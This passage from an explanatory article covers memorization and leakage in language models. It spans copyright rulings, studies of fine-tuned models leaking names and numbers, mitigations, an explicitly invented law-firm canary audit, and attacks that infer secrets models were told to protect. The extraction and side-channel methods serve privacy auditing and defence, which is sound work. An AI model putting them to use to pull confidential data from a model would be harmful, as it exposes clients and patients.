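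Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to be more selective. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. They predict that judges will find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, which leads to different results for different books:

- Llama 3.1 70B generates nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short opening prompt, and does so every time. A court would probably find a copy.
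- The model does not reproduce *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts. A court would find no copy, at least on current evidence.
- Some works appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that these are probably not copies either.

For the last group, they argue that if one attempt in 1,000 yields a passage from a book, the other 999 yield other texts, and nobody would say the model had stored all of those in advance. They compare the model to Microsoft Word, which can be used to produce any novel without containing them all. They also give the best reply to this argument. The memorized passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has one in 100 million, which clearly sets the passage apart.

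Cooper co-wrote both articles, and their positions can be reconciled. Lemley and Cooper accept that a one-in-1,000 probability is far too high for coincidence and therefore shows memorization. They dispute only whether it amounts to a fixed copy under the statute.

Ease of extraction is an unstable test because it depends on the extraction method, as the beam-search results for *The Da Vinci Code* showed. The same weights could come to count as a copy when someone publishes a better search procedure. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer may change with the state of the art, and they would prefer a law based only on what reaches people.

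Haviv and colleagues argue that extraction depends too much on the prompt to show what the model's weights contain. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program supplies much of the image. Lemley and Cooper answer that the model under test writes the text itself, without a separate program, and that a valid procedure rules out the prompt as the source. The second point holds only for studies that use proper controls.

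Lemley has represented defendants in some of the cases the article discusses, including *Kadrey v. Meta*. The article discloses this and adds that he had no clients as of July 2026. That history is relevant when weighing the argument, although the argument doesn't always favour developers. Under it, every download of Llama 3.1 70B would be a new copy of *Harry Potter* and would infringe unless a defence such as fair use applied. No American court had decided the question when the article was written.

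### What does not carry over to confidential files

Copyright protects expression, not facts such as the Halden figure. Lemley and Cooper point out that a model doesn't infringe by memorizing facts or passages too small to protect. Their *Sandman Slim* experiment shows that a test for copied prose can miss disclosed facts. The model failed to reproduce Kadrey's prose but named his hero, James Stark, whose name wasn't in the prompt. It may have learned the name from reviews. This is harmless to the novelist, but a firm whose model named a client would already have broken its promise of confidentiality.

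The number of attempts needed to extract a text also matters differently for confidentiality than for copyright. Lemley and Cooper suggest that courts might ignore a copy that takes 1,000 tries to extract, because users "probably won't persist merely to extract content they can already access elsewhere". The Halden memo is unpublished, so the other side's insurer has good reason to persist.

The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible because GEMA's prompts were simple, but they accepted that responsibility can shift to a user who provokes an output. That is a sensible way to decide who infringed a songwriter's rights, but it would do little to reassure a client, because a firm that keeps secrets has to guard against people who try to get them.

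The courts' reasoning about coincidence is also hard to apply to short secrets. A chatbot might guess a settlement figure, especially a round one, whereas a verse is too long to guess. A single screenshot of the figure would therefore be much weaker evidence than a screenshot of song lyrics. A client could still prove a leak by showing that the chatbot repeatedly gave the true figure and hardly ever gave comparable ones.

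The claimants in *Kadrey* and *Getty* had to prove their case, and missing evidence of memorization counted against them. A client who sues over a leak will usually carry that burden too. But a company that tells a European regulator its model is anonymous has to produce the evidence itself. When the company has to prove safety, an expert's failure to extract more than fifty words shows little about prompts the expert didn't try. A court may also never consider memorization tests if, as in *Heppner*, the provider's terms defeat the claim to secrecy.

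Rule 702 would limit that expert in an American court as well. If a test of one prompt finds no leak, the firm's expert could reliably testify to the highest leak rate consistent with that result for that prompt. Testimony that the model "cannot disclose" the Halden figure would go beyond what the method shows, and the client's lawyer could ask the judge to exclude it.

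## Assessing a model fine-tuned on client files

A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own files can test it more thoroughly than any outsider can. Several research groups have run such tests on models fine-tuned on medical notes, job applications and essays.

### What leaks from private records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries to write each patient's follow-up plan. People's names appeared in the text the model read but not in the plans it learned to write. To test for leakage, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter, and checked whether it completed the name.

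In one run, the fine-tuned model gave the right name 91 times, while the original model, which had never seen the summaries, gave it 25 times. But each model produced only 15 different names. Common German surnames are fairly easy to guess from a first letter, so many of the 15 were probably guesses. The result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning exposed any one patient.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted 800 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of four small models, each between 1 and 50 times, and then tested whether the models could fill them in. Among details that appeared ten times, Llama 3.2 1B correctly filled in 64 percent and Gemma 2 2B 88 percent, while Gemma 3 1B filled in almost none. At 50 copies, Gemma 3 filled in 62 percent and VaultGemma 46 percent. VaultGemma's privacy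 guarantee didn't prevent this because it doesn't cover later fine-tuning.

Noor and colleagues had used a different group of details for each number of copies, so they also tested Gemma 2 with the same 50 details throughout. The model revealed none of them after one copy, 36 percent after five and 90 percent after ten. This is the study's most important result for a law firm, because a firm's secrets recur across documents.

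Szep and colleagues found a much weaker link, with the number of times a name appeared in the summaries explaining less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. The two results are compatible if the strength of the link depends on what the model has to learn. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the private detail from text that lacked it, whereas the hospital model only received the names as input.

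In an experiment at OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (*Unmasking the Secret Code*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' queries and repeat a four-digit code in each answer. When the query contained the code, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 repetitions, a typical code ranked about 4,400th of 10,000 possible codes once the researchers removed it from the query, which is roughly what chance would produce. When the query never contained the code, at least half of the codes ranked first after 16 repetitions. A firm therefore probably takes a smaller risk by training a model to summarise memos than by training it to write memos from short instructions.

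Language may also affect how much a model memorizes, though the evidence is weak. In *The Model’s Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2026) fine-tuned small models on 10,000 medical texts in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Given five-word prompts, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 different training passages and the English one fewer than 1,000. They attribute this to the structure of the languages. But each language had a different base model, and the counts have no matched controls, so differences between the base models or stock medical phrases could explain the gap. Membership inference on a second set of models was close to chance, with AUCs from 0.497 for Spanish to 0.569 for English.

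Szep and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training one model on synthetic financial documents in seven languages. Extraction rates differed by only about two to four percentage points, and Italian was among the lowest. A firm that works in several languages should test extraction in each of them.

### Training choices that raise leakage

*TRAP* compares training choices on three sets of documents: student essays with annotated personal details, invented job applications, and published clinical cases to which the researchers attached invented patient numbers. In the clinical test, they trained a model to diagnose a numbered patient from the case report, then gave it only the number, so a correct diagnosis had to come from memory.

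Training for too long had the clearest effect on memorization. Developers normally stop training when the model's error on held-out text stops falling, but memorization kept rising until training had run roughly ten times as long. Across 35 matched pairs of runs on the job applications, secrets from the training data were on average 2.6 times as probable as unseen ones at the normal stopping point, and 112 times as probable after longer training. Higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments to the weights at each step, also increased memorization, even when models fitted their training data equally well. Smaller training sets increased it too. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the normal point.

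Stopping training early protects rare secrets least. In one experiment, 20 of 2,000 job-application files included a question about the applicant's favourite number, and the answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. The other files kept the average error falling, so training went through the data about ten times instead of once. The smaller of two models then gave the exact numbers seven times as often as when the researchers trained it on the 20 files alone, and the larger one twice as often. The Halden figure is similar, because it is an unpredictable item inside predictable text. A firm can't conclude from a good average error that such items are safe.

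### How far mitigations help

Szep and colleagues compared four ways of reducing leakage from the discharge summaries. The table's figures for three of the methods are averages over several training runs. The task score measures how closely the generated follow-up plans match the real ones.

| Training method | Task score | Correct names given | Different names given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
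| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 13.0 |
| Unlearning (further training to suppress listed names) | 0.700 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| Preference training (further training to favour masked text) | 0.721 | 31.0 | 13.0 |

The best method cut the number of correct names by 40 percent, but the number of different names hardly changed. The fourth method, which penalised the model during training for predicting names on a list, made the problem worse. In a single run, the model gave correct names 6,841 times, compared with 91 after ordinary fine-tuning. The ranking of the methods also changed with model size. On a model with eight billion weights, preference training cut the count from 48 to 3, while the count with differential privacy was 50.

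Noor and colleagues tested DP-SGD's clipping with and without its added noise. Clipping alone delayed leakage from Llama 3.2 1B, which revealed almost none of the details that appeared ten times but all of those that appeared 50 times. On Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised leakage at 50 copies from 62 to 83 percent. With noise added, at an epsilon of 5, none of the four models revealed any details in 9,600 attempts. The formal guarantee covers one training example and sets no useful limit on leakage of a phone number that appears 50 times, so for such details the absence of leaks is only a test result. The noise also greatly reduced accuracy on a reasoning task with three possible answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 81 percent with clipping alone to 47 percent, and VaultGemma's fell from 64 to 32 percent, which is no better than guessing.

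The TRAP method is more promising for preserving accuracy. A developer splits the files in half and trains a reference model on one half. While training the real model on the other half, the developer penalises it for every token to which it gives a much higher probability than the reference does. The developer doesn't have to list the secrets. In the experiment with 20 favourite numbers, the penalty reduced the AUC of the strongest membership test from about 0.76 to 0.57 with almost no loss of accuracy. Differential privacy reached similar AUCs only when the model's prediction error was at least four times as high. With so few secrets, luck alone can produce an AUC of 0.63, so the penalised model may have leaked nothing measurable. But the method offers no guarantee, the finished model learns from only half the files, and the researchers didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

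The firm can also remove names and other identifiers before training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that this reduces leakage but may not eliminate it.

### An invented case: 500 clients and one model

This example uses an invented firm and invented test results. The firm has 500 clients and fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 of their documents so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Staff on every matter use the same model through a chat window.

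The firm first lists what the model must not reveal. For Halden, this is the settlement figure, in digits or in words, and the fact that Halden is a client. Checking for the client relationship requires a membership test, and the rest of this example covers the settlement figure.

The protected unit is the client rather than the document, because the firm made its promise to Halden. The figure appears in six documents: three drafts of the memo, two emails and the settlement agreement.

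The attacker is a curious associate on another matter who can use only the chat window. The firm's system cuts off anyone who asks about the same matter more than 1,000 times. Someone who steals the weights could do much more, so the firm would have to assess that risk separately.

This description of the attacker determines how small the probabilities must be. If the model spread its wrong answers evenly over the 4,000 multiples of 250 below a million, most figures in 1,000 answers would appear only once. A true figure with a probability of one in 1,000 would also appear about once, so the attacker could not distinguish it from the wrong ones. At one in 200, it would appear about five times and stand out. The firm therefore counts a figure as extracted if its probability reaches one in 1,000 for any tested prompt.

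Suppose, for simplicity, that every document contains one confidential figure. The firm draws 200 of the 20,000 documents at random. For each, it adds an invented counterpart, called a canary, to the training data, with new names and a figure picked at random from the 4,000. If the original figure recurs in five related documents, the firm writes five related documents for the invented figure too. The firm then uses the model trained with the canaries instead of retraining without them, because a second training run might expose different records.

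The firm should match its canaries to the real files in wording and spread them through training in the same way. When Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight copies of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last, the typical rank of the code rose from about 1,000th to 90th of 10,000. The effect could reverse if the learning rate falls during training. Canaries also affected one another. Codes that appeared four times looked barely memorized when every canary appeared four times, but at least half of them ranked first when other canaries appeared more often.

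The secrets must also be hard to guess. In an experiment in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), guessing alone reproduced 32.1 percent of the canaries with fewer than about 550 equally likely values, and none of 39 harder ones. A list of 4,000 figures is well above that number.

**Computing and calibrating.** The firm runs 30 prompts for each canary and records the probability the model gives the true figure. The prompts include plain questions and the preceding text at several lengths, with and without chat formatting. No canary's true figure reaches a probability of one in 1,000, and the highest is one in 1,400.

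The firm then ranks each true figure against 999 others drawn at random from the same list, using each figure's highest probability over the 30 prompts. By chance, about two of the 200 true figures should rank in the top ten, but the firm finds 14. The probability of getting that many by chance is far below one in a million, so the model has memorized some of the figures. Subtracting the expected two leaves 12, or 6 percent of the 200. The same rate in the real files would mean about 1,200 documents with a measurable trace.

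None of the 200 canaries was extractable. By the 3/n rule, up to about 1.5 percent of the documents, or some 300, could still be exposed if the canaries are representative. Those 300 could each belong to a different client, which would affect more than half of the firm's clients. To lower the limit to one document, the firm would need 60,000 canaries, or three invented documents for every real one.

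The firm can narrow the gap with less computation by running the same 30 prompts on the real figures, which takes 600,000 readings for 20,000 documents. This test covers only the secrets the firm can list and the prompts it tries. The firm still needs the canaries to tell memorization from a good guess.

The 14 memorized canaries should worry the firm because a prompt it didn't try might raise one of their figures above the threshold. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* describes models that revealed a secret when prompted with a special trigger, but not when prompted with the text that preceded the secret in training.

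Because the figure appears in six documents, the firm would have to use differential privacy with the client as the unit of privacy. A batch that includes a tenth of the firm's data would then contain 50 units instead of 2,000, leaving far fewer contributions to outweigh the noise. Noor's models lost much of their accuracy even with 75,000 examples and protection only for single examples, so a model trained with client-level protection on 500 clients would probably be useless. Szep and colleagues couldn't test protection for whole patients because their records weren't grouped by patient.

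Given these results, the firm shouldn't share the model across matters. It could replace the figures with placeholders, train again at a lower learning rate and repeat the test, or not train on the files at all.

### What leaks without training

All of these tests check for secrets in the model's weights, so none would catch a secret that leaks from the current conversation. For example, an assistant given the Halden memo and told to keep the figure secret could still reveal it in a letter to the other side.

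Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for it. The researchers then sent ordinary, unrelated requests and trained a small program to infer the number from the answers. The program recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Opus. For eight-digit secrets, it got 41 percent of the individual digits right for Gemini, while guessing would get 10 percent.

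The leakage probably occurs because a model told to protect a number avoids writing it, which leaves a pattern. An attacker can learn the pattern by giving the same public model invented secrets and recording what it writes. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage for numbers of four digits or more. The attack works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the instructions name the protected value.

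With a one-line instruction, the program did no better than chance on Opus, but with a detailed confidentiality policy it got 64 percent of the digits right. A firm that writes a longer policy to protect the Halden figure may make the figure easier to recover, so it is safer to leave it out of the conversation.

Information can also leak through style. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and asked them for a short story. No story contained the word. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. It was right up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One model with the secret word "violin" wrote about an old stringed instrument. When the researchers told models to avoid every association with the word, most strayed so far from it that the second model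 tended to pick the wrong story, and reversing its choices recovered much of the signal.

Short jokes leaked nothing, and only one of the five models tested leaked clearly in five-paragraph essays. Legal drafting probably resembles the essays more than the stories, but nobody has tested legal drafting. A negotiating position is at greater risk than a figure, because an assistant with information that Halden is desperate to settle might write less firmly.

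Logs and document stores are a simpler route to client information. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy research concentrates too much on memorization and neglects such leaks. They reviewed the main providers' terms in autumn 2025. Anthropic could keep a conversation for up to ten years if the user had rated an answer. A court order of May 2025 had required OpenAI to preserve consumer conversations that users had deleted, although business customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt. They also mention that public links exposed 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok. The firm keeps its own logs too, and an associate with access to them could read a colleague's questions about Halden without attacking the model.

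### Ways to avoid the question

The firm can choose a design that keeps each client's secrets out of any weights another client's team can reach. Each such design requires the firm to check something else instead of measuring memorization.

| Option | Leak it removes | What the firm still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No training on client inputs | Memorization of anything that staff type or upload | The provider's contract, account settings and retention periods |
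| One model per client | Leaks between clients through the weights | The system that sends each user to the right model |
| Retrieval with access controls | Memorization, if nobody also trains on the documents | The permission check and the lists behind it |

A no-training contract is the simplest option, and the firm can enforce it in court. But the firm can't inspect the provider's training data, so it depends on the provider's word and on any independent audit. It should disable feedback buttons, which can override the usual terms, and keep staff from using personal accounts. The contract doesn't cover documents the provider obtained earlier from elsewhere.

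The firm can afford one model per client if it trains a small add-on to the weights, called an adapter, for each client and leaves the original model unchanged. It can delete the adapter when the client leaves. With an average of 40 documents per client, each adapter will probably memorize more than a shared model would, because smaller training sets increased memorization in the TRAP experiments. The extra memorization is acceptable if everyone who can use the adapter is entitled to read the client's whole file, but not if the client has given some facts only to a partner. A request sent to the wrong client's adapter by mistake could also expose more of that client's files than a shared model would.

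With retrieval, the documents stay in a store that the chatbot searches, and the search program must check the user's permissions before any text reaches the model. A firm that lets the model see everything and tells it what to withhold relies on the kind of instruction that failed in Fairoze's experiments. Permission lists go out of date when people change teams, and copies of retrieved text can survive in logs and shared conversations. But these are ordinary security problems, and an auditor can test without statistics whether the search returns the Halden memo to a user who lacks permission.

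This firm's best choice is retrieval with a provider that doesn't train on client inputs. If it also wants the model to learn its style, it can fine-tune on documents after removing the clients' facts from them.

### What the firm can promise

Suppose the firm keeps the shared model anyway and has to tell its clients something. It could choose from three wordings:

1. "Your information cannot resurface."
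2. "We tested the model and found no leaks of client information."
3. "In December 2026 we tested our drafting model for leaks through the staff chat window. We planted 200 invented settlement figures in its training documents and tried 30 prompts on each. No figure had a chance of one in 1,000 or more of appearing in an answer. At 95 percent confidence, this still allows up to 1.5 percent of similar documents to be exposed. The model retains traces of some figures. We did not test against someone who has a copy of the model, or for leaks from conversations and logs. We will repeat the test by June 2027 and whenever we retrain the model."

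No evidence supports the first wording. The test used 30 prompts per canary, and its results show that the model memorized some of the figures.

The second statement is literally true of the extraction test, but a client would probably take it to mean that there is nothing to find. It leaves out the 14 memorized canaries and the 300 documents that might be exposed.

The evidence supports the third if the canaries resemble the real files and the firm carries out the later tests. Some clients will read it, understand the risk correctly and refuse consent. If the firm switches to retrieval, it can offer them a shorter promise, "We do not train any model on your documents", and support it with contracts, settings and training records.
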